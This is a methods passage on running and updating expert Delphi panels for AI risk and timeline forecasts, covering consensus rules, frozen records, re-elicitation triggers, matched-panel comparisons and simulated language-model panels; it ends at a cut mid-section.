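Scheibe and colleagues called answers stable if the change was less than 15% and recommended another round if it was more. Their rule doesn't cover a change of exactly 15%, so organisers have to decide in advance how to treat it. In their own class of 21, they labelled three net changes (14.3%) "just stable". For one of the nine goals, net changes fell from six (28.6%) between the first two rounds to two (9.5%) between the second and third. By then, only one goal was still unstable.

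The 15% threshold came from this one experiment. Scheibe and colleagues noticed that about 15% of people who had already chosen the group's most common rating moved away from it in the next round, and took this as the normal amount of random movement. They acknowledged that no statistical theory supported the figure. The threshold is also awkward for small panels. In a panel of nine, one net change is 11% and two are 22%, so only one falls below the threshold.

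The calculation counts net changes, so it misses individual changes that cancel out. If one expert moves from 2 to 4 and another from 4 to 2, the counts stay the same. Scheibe and colleagues accepted this because they were interested in the group's opinion. Organisers who want to know whether individuals have settled on an answer should also count how many people changed theirs.

Two experts rarely give exactly the same probability, so the organisers have to sort the answers into bands, such as 0.1% to 0.3% and 0.3% to 1%. Wide bands make answers look more stable, so the organisers should choose the bands before the first round. They should also check how far people moved, since the formula treats a change from 1% to 2% the same as a change from 1% to 90% if both cross into another band.

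Answers can also stop changing because people are tired. Towards the end of a session, some participants in Brockhoff's groups used the system for exchanging information to show one another their impatience.

### Three rounds with 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the largest recent Delphi study of AI risks, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries over three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds. The second and third rounds used pre-filled forms.

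The study covered 24 risks. Experts gave detailed ratings only for those they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organisations and governments took no extra measures against AI risks, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. If they took practical, cost-effective measures, it stayed above 10% for five. The researchers caution that small changes to the definitions of harm could move a risk across the 10% line.

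The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable various groups and industries were to each risk and how much responsibility various groups had for dealing with it. The researchers reported consensus on a rating if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it.

That is the definition in the methods section. In a supplementary file, the requirement is that more than 50% be on the median, and the captions of the supplementary charts include only the 90% condition. Suppose 100 experts rate an item, with 7 choosing 2, 20 choosing 3, 55 choosing 4 and 18 choosing 5. The median is 4, and 93% of answers are within one point of it, but only 55% are exactly on it. These experts have reached consensus under the supplementary file's definition but not under the one in the methods section.

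Consensus was much more common at the top of the scale. Where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of ratings of the groups met the test for consensus, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The experts may really have agreed more about extreme cases. But the scale also ends at 5, so people who disagree about how extreme a case is all have to choose the same number.

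The researchers don't report how far answers moved between rounds or how many items reached consensus in total. They considered measuring stability but decided readers would find it harder to interpret. The pre-filled forms would also have complicated such a measure by making unread answers look stable.

The researchers didn't test the probabilities of harm for consensus, because each expert had given a whole distribution. The figures of 10% and above are therefore averages. The researchers say that experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was, so citing these figures as a consensus overstates what the study found.

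One question, about harm to AI systems themselves, remained unclear through all three rounds. The scale described only harm to people, property, institutions and the environment. The researchers told experts to adapt the column on human rights, but their comments showed that they did so in different ways. The researchers left these ratings out of the main charts and published them separately with an explanation. This was a good solution, because answers can become stable over more rounds even if experts interpret the question differently.

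### Real-time Delphi

In a real-time Delphi, experts can change their answers at any time during a set period, rather than in rounds. They log in to an online questionnaire as often as they like and see the current median and other people's reasons. In 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded work on this approach to collect judgments faster in tactical situations. It also suits panels on AI whose members live in different time zones.

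Without a last round, the estimates have to freeze when the organisers close the questionnaire. In some exercises, they close it when they are satisfied with the answers. This is risky because they can watch the median move and stop when they like the result. They should announce a closing time in advance and let the software enforce it.

Experts who use a real-time Delphi also have different information when they answer. The first person to log in sees no other answers, while the last sees everyone's. Someone who answers on the first day and never returns leaves an estimate that may be three weeks old by the time the questionnaire closes. Two changes would make the frozen answers easier to compare:

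- The software hides the group's answers until an expert has saved a first estimate, and then keeps that estimate permanently. The organisers can use these first estimates much as they would use a first round.
- In the last two or three days, the organisers ask everyone to log in once more and confirm or change their answers. They mark the answers of people who don't respond as unconfirmed.

The software should also save every change, along with its time and the median the expert saw. Otherwise, the organisers will have only the final answers and won't be able to tell whether experts were following the group.

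### News that arrives while the survey is open

The longer a survey stays open, the more likely it is that some panelists will answer before a piece of news and others after it. This happened in a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel that was open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, which the institute describes in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Among other things, the panel had to forecast the longest "80% time horizon" that any AI system would reach by the end of 2026. The testing group METR measures this horizon for each system. It is the length of task, in time taken by a human expert, at which METR expects the system to succeed 80% of the time.

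When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The record had therefore covered 84% of the distance from 1.5 hours to the experts' median in 18 of the 255 days until the end of the year. A record can't fall unless METR corrects a measurement, so the public's median forecast was already too low. Only people who answered after 8 May and had seen the result could rule out every value below 3.1 hours.

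The organisers could have extended the deadline to give everyone time to consider the result, but people who had already answered would have had to come back, and another model might have been released during the extension. Leading laboratories release models so often that a panel that waits for a quiet period may never finish.

The organisers could have asked the affected question again and kept both sets of answers. This would have required one extra question and shown how the news changed people's forecasts. However, some people wouldn't have replied the second time, so the organisers would have had to compare answers only from those who responded both times.

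The organisers could also have split the sample by when people answered. Suppose 170 people answered before the update, with a median of 3.3 hours, and 30 answered after it, with a median of 4.2. The median of all 200 answers would probably be close to 3.3 and would barely show the effect of the news. Comparing the two groups would reveal it, although people who answer at the last minute may differ from the rest in other ways. The organisers could check for this with a question that the news doesn't affect. If late respondents also gave unusual answers to that question, the news probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

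The Forecasting Research Institute published the medians and told readers about METR's update. This option takes the least work and is reasonable if most people have already answered. But the disclosure would be more useful if it included the number of answers that arrived after the update and the median excluding those answers.

Organisers should record the time of every answer, since this takes almost no effort. Before the survey opens, they should also decide what kind of news would make them ask a question again. For a question about a record, for example, they might ask again if a new result is more than halfway from the starting value to the panel's median. METR's update would easily have met that test. For smaller news, splitting the sample and disclosing the result is enough.

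The evidence cut-off also needs a precise definition. METR says a measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks and that it may publish the result much later. It also doesn't test every leading system. "Evidence available on 20 April" could therefore mean the systems that existed on that day, the tests METR had finished or the results it had published. Published results are the best choice because everyone on the panel can see them.

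### What the frozen record should contain

Once the last answers are in, the organisers should save a record that would let a stranger reconstruct the exercise. It should contain:

- the exact wording of every scenario and question, including any clarifications and the date on which each expert received them
- the evidence cut-off and the version of the evidence dossier
- each person's answers in every round, under a code name, with the time of each answer
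- the reasons that people gave for their answers, including reasons for leaving an estimate unchanged
- the rule for combining the answers, and rules for deciding on consensus, rescaling ranges and dealing with missing answers
- the date and time of the freeze
- a copy that nobody can change without others noticing.

The rules should be in the protocol before the first round, and the frozen record should contain the same version. This would have prevented the confusion over the definition of consensus in the 272-expert study.

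An easy way to make a copy tamper-evident is to publish its hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the file. Changing even one digit in the file produces a completely different code. The organisers should publish the code on the day of the freeze, as soon as the survey closes, because it proves only that the file hasn't changed since the code was published. They can keep the file private until they are ready to release it, and anyone who receives it can then recalculate the code and check that it matches. The file should also contain a long random number, because otherwise someone could work out the contents of a very short file by trying every plausible answer until the code matched.

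Code names don't always protect people's identities, since experts may mention their employer or their own research when they give reasons. The organisers can publish an edited version of the reasons and keep the original in the private file, with a separate hash for each.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds a freeze into its data. The benchmark compares how people and AI systems forecast future events, using questions from forecasting websites, prediction markets and sources such as weather records. When the researchers survey human forecasters, they fix the questions ten days before the forecasts are due. The AI teams receive their questions 24 hours before the same deadline, so people and AI systems can use the same information.

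Each question has three entries about the freeze: the date and time, the relevant value then, and an explanation of the value. The explanation is needed because the number could be a probability or a measurement. For a question about whether one variety will make up less than half of the world's banana exports, the value is the probability given by Metaculus users. For a question about the temperature at a French weather station, it would be a measurement that forecasters have to compare with a later one.

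These entries let anyone check whether a forecaster did better than someone who just copied the website's probability on the day of the freeze. An expert panel could allow the same check by recording the current benchmark score or the latest Metaculus forecast beside each question.

Saving the complete wording also helps people find mistakes. In the banana example in Karger and colleagues' paper, the question comes from Metaculus, but forecasters read in the introduction that the predictions come from another website, Manifold. Readers can spot the mismatch only because the record includes the introduction as well as the question.

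The researchers also fix a rule for missing forecasts. If an AI system doesn't answer a question from a forecasting website, they use the website's own forecast, and for questions from other sources they use 50%. This makes sense in a competition, where everyone needs a score on the same questions. On an expert panel, the same rule would record an opinion that nobody expressed, so missing answers should stay blank.

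### Whether one number hides too much

Some critics object that a frozen probability looks more certain than it is. An expert who has studied a risk for years and one who is mostly guessing can both write 25%, and after the freeze their answers look the same.

Lohn (2026) makes this argument in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He imagines that you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so your evidence supports rolling a star with a strength of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only two sides are definitely blank, so as many as four could have stars, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars. That answer doesn't show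 that you haven't seen half of the die.

Lohn suggests describing an expert's view of a catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, and Plausibility is 1 − *N*. The probability depends only on the evidence for and against:

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

An expert with *C* = 0.25, *N* = 0.75 and no ignorance gives a probability of 25%, and so does an expert with *C* = 0.001, *N* = 0.003 and *I* = 0.996, who knows almost nothing. Lohn applies this to the 2023 project that brought together sceptics and people concerned about AI catastrophe. In his figures, the two groups' probabilities differed by a factor of 250, but he shows that they could have had the same Belief in catastrophe. They would then have disagreed about the evidence against it and about how much they didn't know. The organisers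 didn't ask participants about this, so nobody can tell whether it was the case.

Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that an event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Both questions are worth adding to an AI forecasting panel, particularly for risks with no past cases. If most of the panel reports little evidence either way, a decision-maker may choose to fund more research before acting on the probability.

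The three numbers are harder to use as a replacement for probability. When ignorance is high, tiny changes in them have large effects. If the expert who knows almost nothing lowers *N* from 0.003 to 0.001, their probability jumps from 25% to 50%. Combining experts' judgments is also difficult. If one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and both are ignorant about the rest, Lohn's calculation gives a combined Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. If they instead put the remaining 85% and 80% on no catastrophe, Belief falls to about 3% or 4% and Plausibility is either 4% or 32%, depending on the formula. Lohn admits that this is an important shortcoming, and that people have had less practice judging Belief and Plausibility than probabilities.

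Organisers can keep the probability, which they need to calculate Brier scores, and freeze each expert's answers to Lohn's two questions with it. They don't have to combine those answers into a group figure. The frozen record contains every individual estimate, so the published result can show the full spread of probabilities and how much evidence the experts thought they had.

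## Asking the panel again after new evidence

Organisers may need to contact a panel again after the last round. In a follow-up session, the organisers finish the original exercise, for example by collecting a missing answer or asking an expert to confirm a rescaled range. The questions, dossier and evidence cut-off stay the same, and the answers go into the original record. In a re-elicitation, the organisers start a new exercise with a new cut-off and a new freeze to find out what the experts think now.

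An estimate made after new evidence appears belongs in a new exercise, even if it is called a follow-up. Suppose a panel closes in April, a much more capable AI system comes out in May, and an expert supplies a missing estimate in June. That expert has seen evidence that the rest of the panel didn't have when they made their estimates.

Organisers keep the old estimates in the record beside the new ones, just as they keep first-round answers within an exercise. Anyone who later reviews a decision from 2025 needs the estimate the decision-makers had then, even if the panel gave a better one in 2026. Organisers can mark the old figure as superseded so that nobody quotes it as current.

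### Fixed dates and triggers

With a fixed calendar, organisers ask the panel again at set intervals, such as every six months, whatever has happened in between. This prevents them from picking a moment when the news favours the answer they want. But an estimate can stay in use for months after new evidence has made it outdated. Sarma and colleagues warn that even yearly assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s.

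They recommend adding triggers, which are observable events that prompt a reassessment. Their examples include an AI system that can complete several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Organisers could check the software trigger with a test, but they would need to define "substantially automating" as carefully as the terms in any forecasting question.

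The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made an unscheduled update in November 2026, after METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Until then, even the group's most bullish forecaster had given only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. Afterwards, all the forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. However, METR's range for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues warned that their hurried modelling might contain errors. A scheduled forecast a few months later would show whether the change lasted.

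Triggers can also bias a series of estimates, because people tend to choose dramatic events and forget that a lack of news is evidence too. Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that AI will reach some capability by 2028, and a 25% chance that a striking result in the next six months will raise that estimate to 60%. If no such result appears, the estimate should fall to 20%, since 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. Organisers who ask again only after striking results would record the rise to 60% but never the fall to 20%.

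An AI panel therefore needs both. The calendar catches slow changes and quiet periods, and triggers catch news that can't wait.

A falsified assumption is a good reason to ask the panel again, even if the forecast is still open. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The question didn't resolve, because Anthropic had already released both. But some forecasters had expected a restriction to come late because they thought companies' voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary. The suspension weakened that argument, though it fitted another of their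 arguments, that governments usually regulate the use of AI rather than its release. Organisers who had recorded these reasons could ask those forecasters again without repeating the whole survey.

### How nuclear regulators decide whether a study still stands

Engineers who estimate earthquake hazards at nuclear plants have a procedure for deciding when to update an old study. In 1997, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) issued recommendations on using experts, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts studies that follow them. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes a completed study as a snapshot in time. New data, models or methods can prompt a review, and the US Department of Energy also requires a review at least every ten years for its nuclear facilities.

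SSHAC studies have four levels, and those at levels 3 and 4 involve many experts and several workshops. To review a level 3 or 4 study, a small team first carries out a level 1 study, the simplest kind, using everything that has become available since the original. The level 1 study still needs peer review. The team then compares the two studies on six factors. The right-hand column lists what each factor could mean for an AI forecast.

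| Earthquake study | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Data, models or methods have changed | New test results, incidents or laboratory trials |
| Inputs to the calculation have changed | A new estimate for one step of an attack |
| The average calculated hazard has changed | A new overall probability of harm |
| The technical justification has changed | Experts' written reasons no longer hold |
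| The hazard exceeds what engineers designed the plant for | The risk exceeds what safeguards can handle |
| The resulting risk exceeds the safety target | The risk exceeds a limit that a government or company has set |

The review can end in five ways:

- Replace: experts carry out a complete new study.
- Revise: they redo only the affected parts.
- Refine: they adapt a regional study to one site.
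- Correct: someone fixes a non-technical error in the documents and openly records the change.
- No update: the old study remains in use.

"Revise" here refers to part of a study, whereas elsewhere in elicitation a revision is an expert's change of mind.

The most useful idea for AI forecasts is to do a quick check before deciding whether to reconvene the panel. Two analysts could update the dossier, make rough new estimates and ask an outsider to review them. The separate factor for technical justification is also worth copying. An expert who once put a risk at 1% because AI couldn't plan long tasks might now keep it there because safeguards have improved. A reader who relies on the old reason will then watch for the wrong warning signs.

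Partial updates also suit AI forecasts. In the June 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Evidence that progress is rapid only requires giving more weight to the second estimate, but evidence that safeguards don't work would be a reason to ask the experts for both estimates again.

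Other parts of the procedure are harder to apply to AI forecasts. The faults under a power plant hardly change in ten years, so an update mostly reflects better knowledge, whereas AI itself changes between surveys. Nuclear plants also have design limits and safety targets to compare with a new estimate. Many AI forecasts have neither, so organisers would first have to ask the decision-maker what level of risk would change a decision.

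The NRC sets no explicit threshold for a significant difference and leaves this to expert judgment. Organisers of AI forecasting panels should be stricter, because they often have a stake in the published number. For example, they could decide in advance to reconvene the panel if the quick check changes the estimate by at least a factor of two.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for about three years. The panel started with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute added 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public for comparison.

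Members answer a new survey, or "wave", roughly once a month. The surveys have covered robotics, the economy, security, AI research and catastrophic risk, among other topics. As questions resolve, the institute plans to score the forecasts, identify the most accurate people and compare the groups.

A monthly survey can go months without asking the panel to revisit a forecast. Each wave mostly covers new questions, so the institute ran seven waves before repeating one. New questions widen the range of forecasts, but the panel has given most of those forecasts on only one date.

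Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. With this much disagreement, a change in who answers can easily shift the average.

### The first repeated question

The repeated question was about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists gave a probability for each level of a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10 ("of the epoch"). A person's expected level is the sum of the levels, each multiplied by its probability, so someone who puts 50% on level 7 and 50% on level 9 has an expected level of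 8.

Panelists first answered in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. It compared the public's answers separately.

| Mean expected level | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
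| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, superforecasters had underestimated AI more than experts had, so they may have been catching up. We can't tell from this comparison whether either group is now right.

Some individual answers changed much more than the averages did. Of the 264 people, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% (about 40) rose by more than one level, and 11% (about 29) fell by more than one level, becoming much less impressed by AI's prospects.

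Some of the other 74% may also have changed their opinions. A person who moved from 7.2 to 8.1 would count as staying within one level, although that is more than four times the experts' average change. These smaller changes may explain most of the overall rise. If the large rises and falls both averaged 1.5 levels, together they would have raised the mean by only 0.15 × 1.5 − 0.11 × 1.5 = 0.06.

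An expected level also doesn't show how a person spread their probabilities. Someone who is certain of level 8 has the same expected level as someone who puts 50% on level 6 and 50% on level 10, but only the second person sees a serious chance of something comparable to the rise of humans. The institute therefore also reported the level each person considered most likely. Among matched experts, the share choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. That increase can include people who moved down from higher levels as well as people who moved up. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from "decade" to "century".

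The comparison leaves out roughly a third of the experts and superforecasters on the original panel. If people who found AI less interesting were more likely to stop answering, the rise in the matched group would be larger than the rise across the whole panel.

### When new members look like new opinions

Comparing a matched panel, made up only of experts who answered both times, is still much safer than comparing everyone who answered each time. In an invented example, four experts estimate a risk in summer, and by spring one has left and another has joined.

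| | Summer | Spring |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20% | 25% |
| Expert B | 20% | 25% |
| Expert C | 30% | 35% |
| Expert D | 70% | left |
| Expert E | not yet a member | 15% |
| Mean of all answers | 35% | 25% |
| Mean of A, B and C | 23% | 28% |

Only three people answered twice, and all three became more worried. The mean of all answers still fell by ten percentage points because the other respondents differed between rounds, so the fall does not show that any expert became less worried.

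Organisers should publish one comparison limited to people who answered in both rounds and another that uses everyone's answers. The first shows how individuals changed their judgments. The second is a better guide to current opinion if the organisers have recruited new members to keep the panel representative. Recruitment matters more as a panel gets older, because people who joined in 2025 may not represent the field in 2028.

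### New samples in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, invites authors who have recently published at leading AI venues instead of trying to bring the same people back. According to its methods *FAQ*, it ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions. Because each survey uses a fresh sample, dropouts between surveys can't make it unrepresentative, and most respondents haven't practised on the same questions. But the organisers can't observe individuals changing their minds.

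The median date for AI that outperforms people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, only 14 months later. The date for the full automation of labour moved further, from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts had also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, and the number of respondents had risen from about 700 to 2,778.

Some of the 13-year change may therefore reflect who answered. AI Impacts points out that the larger pool gave similar answers about extinction risk, but that doesn't show whether the new venues' authors had similar views on dates. Recalculating the 2023 date using only authors from the original two venues would remove the most obvious difference between the samples, although it would still compare different people.

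The form of the question matters just as much. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year in which a milestone will have a given probability, and others for the probability that it will happen by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that differences in framing can move dates by ten to fifteen years, about as far as the median moved between the two surveys. AI Impacts guards against this by assigning the versions at random and keeping all of them in use. If it had dropped one version in 2023, the median could have jumped without anyone changing their mind.

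Analysts also have to turn the answers into a date. Each respondent gives three pairs, each a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgment (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). If they find a better method, they should apply it to the earlier surveys too, which they can do only because the individual answers are still available.

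The 2023 survey appears to be the latest edition with published results. In October 2025, AI Impacts still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". The 2047 date therefore reflects what respondents thought in late 2023, even when a more recent source quotes it.

### Showing people what they said last time

Organisers again have to choose between blank and pre-filled forms. Most panellists won't remember the exact probabilities they gave nine months ago, so on a blank form they may give different numbers just because they are working them out afresh.

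This random variation can look like a large change of opinion. Suppose nobody's view of AI's impact had changed, but each person's answers varied around their view along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.63 levels. About 26% of people would then move by more than one level between the two surveys, the same share as in the institute's matched panel. This is a reason to trust the average change more than any one person's, but it doesn't show that the panel's changes were random. Random variation alone should produce about as many rises as falls.

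Organisers can get the benefits of both methods by asking twice in the same sitting. Panelists first answer without seeing their previous answer. The software saves the new answer, then shows them the previous one and asks whether the difference reflects a real change of mind. They can then adjust the new answer and give a reason. The organisers keep the previous, new and adjusted answers. They use the same procedure in every later survey, because switching from hiding previous answers to showing them would make opinion look suddenly more stable.

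Organisers can also measure the random variation directly by asking a few questions again after two weeks in which nothing important has happened and seeing how much the answers change.

### Questions whose meaning drifts

A question's meaning can change as AI advances, even if its wording stays the same. "Better than a professional" is a harder standard once professionals use AI themselves. To address this, the Forecasting Research Institute tied its definition of artificial general intelligence in its eighth wave to workers' performance in 2025. The system would have to outperform a worker at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

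The question still depends on future opinion, because panelists forecast whether and when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Membership and standards could both change before then. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Quoting 2050 as the expected arrival date would leave out both the condition and the vote. (The institute had reported the answers to a similar early question as plain probabilities.)

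A footnote in the institute's summary of the survey gives a second definition, AI that exceeds "top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Anyone repeating the question should copy the wording from the original form rather than from a summary.

If an event has the same chance of happening each year, the probability that it happens by a fixed date falls as that date approaches without it happening. At 5% a year, the probability that it happens by the end of 2040 is 54% with 15 years left, and 40% with ten years left if it still hasn't happened. An expert who says 54% both times has become more confident that the event will happen soon.

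AI Impacts makes small edits to its task descriptions to keep them accurate. This is reasonable, but even a small edit can make new answers no longer comparable with earlier ones. When organisers have to reword a question, they can give the old version to a random half of the panel and the new version to the rest. The difference between the two halves' answers estimates the effect of the wording, which organisers can account for when comparing rounds.

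### Rerunning a panel of language models

Reconvening human experts takes so long that the evidence may change again before they finish. *Scalable Delphi* tests a faster option, in which a language model plays the experts on a Delphi panel, each with a different background, and another instance acts as the mediator. Running SaferAI's ransomware study this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11, while a conventional three-round Delphi takes three or four months.

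Researchers can also control what a simulated panel has seen. They can rerun it without one piece of evidence to measure how much that evidence affects the estimates, or start a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. If they continue the same conversation instead, the estimates should be more consistent but less independent. Organisers face the same trade-off when they remind human panelists of their old answers.

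To show how an update would work, the researchers repeated a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. They ran the panel once with the original material and once with observations made after 2018. The new evidence lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11% to 28%. Its median for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres.

It isn't clear that the estimate should have moved so far. The new observations covered only a few years, and they differed from the earlier trend by a fraction of a millimetre, less than their margins of error. The researchers don't claim that the size of the change was right. Repeating both runs several times would at least show how much of the fall was random.

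Replacing the language model is like changing the panel's members. In the first round of the ransomware exercise, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the personas were 0.5 points apart and the models 4.4. Someone who reruns a study with a newer model should also run the old evidence through that model. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the new evidence or the new model changed the estimate.

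### How far the validation goes

The researchers first tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results and descriptions. On three benchmarks, the estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true values at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results.

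When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations on two benchmarks fell below zero, so the panels had been using the information they received. The models' errors on Cybench were also roughly three to four times as large without the other agents' scores, so memory alone doesn't explain the results.

These tests used only one round of estimates, so they did not measure whether simulated discussion improves accuracy. On the benchmark CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see. Forecasting the next generation of AI requires that kind of extrapolation. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

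The researchers then compared simulated panels with human ones. In SaferAI's malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human group by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. In the ransomware study, the models came close to the human medians on probabilities but not always on quantities. Given a baseline of 10 criminal groups, the median estimate for the most capable AI system was 30 from the human experts, 27 from GPT-5.1 and 175 from Claude Opus 4.1. SaferAI's own simulated experts had also done worse on quantities than on probabilities.

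Nobody knows the right answers to these questions, so agreeing with people doesn't prove that the models are accurate. The models disagreed most with people, and often with each other, where the human experts were least certain. For 2050 under high warming, both models gave about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets, compared with 120 for the human panel.

One disagreement in the ransomware study came from a misunderstanding. The form listed an average payment of $550,000 among victims who paid and a 30% payment rate. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel multiplied the two and started from about $165,000, whereas the humans started from $550,000. Feedback made the mistake worse, because one Claude expert that had read the question as intended lowered its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that it was an outlier. The mistake was easy to fix by clarifying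 the question and running it again, after which every simulated expert started close to $550,000.

Feedback also makes simulated experts look more certain than they should, because it moves their answers closer together. *Scalable Delphi* recommends judging uncertainty from the spread of first-round answers and from disagreement between different language models.

Newer evidence about AI forecasters is stronger. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin so small that it could easily be chance. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues that AI now matches or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Much of AI risk elicitation involves conditional forecasts, so good results on ordinary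 questions don't show whether simulated panels can replace experts in this work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several leading language models update their estimates of catastrophic risk in close to real time. For an expert panel, a tool like this could serve the same purpose as the level 1 study in earthquake work. Organisers would rerun the simulated panel each month and ask the human experts again if its estimate moved by more than a preset limit. They should also still consult the human panel on its fixed dates, because a language model may not react to a development that would change an expert's mind.

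## Correcting mistakes after the estimates are frozen

Asking the panel again lets experts record changed beliefs, but it doesn't help an expert who typed 80% instead of 8%, or the readers of a report that describes a question wrongly. Organisers who refuse every change after the freeze will publish typing errors as expert opinion, but the estimates aren't really frozen if organisers accept every change.

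Who may change what depends on where the mistake arose.

| Mistake | Who may change what | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's slip | The expert states the intended number, and the organisers add it beside the original | Until anyone knows the outcome |
| A misread question | The expert answers the question as written, and the organisers keep both answers | Until relevant new evidence appears |
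| A report that misstates what the organisers asked | The authors change the report and leave the estimates alone | Any time |
| An error in aggregation or scoring | The organisers repeat the calculation under the frozen rule | Any time |
| A question that nobody can resolve as written | The organisers use a fallback they wrote in advance, or cancel the question for everyone | Before anyone calculates scores |

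Experts can correct a typing slip even after new evidence appears, but they can replace an answer based on a misreading only before then. Correcting a slip restores the number the expert already had in mind. An expert who misread the question has to make a new estimate, and can't ignore what they have learned since the freeze. Once new evidence has appeared, the organisers can still mark the old answer as misread and publish the aggregate with and without it.

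### Finding slips while experts can still confirm them

Some mistakes show up as contradictions between an expert's answers. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts forecast US economic growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and gave one overall forecast. An expert who forecasts 2%, 3% and 4% for the three scenarios contradicts themselves if they forecast 5% overall.

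The researchers emailed experts whose answers failed this check or one of several others and invited them to reconsider, but told them they didn't have to change any number that reflected their true belief. They then excluded forecasts that still contained this contradiction and compared the results from before and after both steps. The economists' median forecast of yearly growth to 2030 under rapid AI progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, so the revisions and exclusions made little difference.

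Another, riskier check flagged experts who disagreed with more than 85% of participants about the direction in which AI would push an outcome. Such an answer may be a mistake or a considered minority view, and an email pointing out the disagreement could encourage the expert to conform. It is safer to ask "Is this the number you meant?" without mentioning anyone else's answer.

### A share reported as a probability

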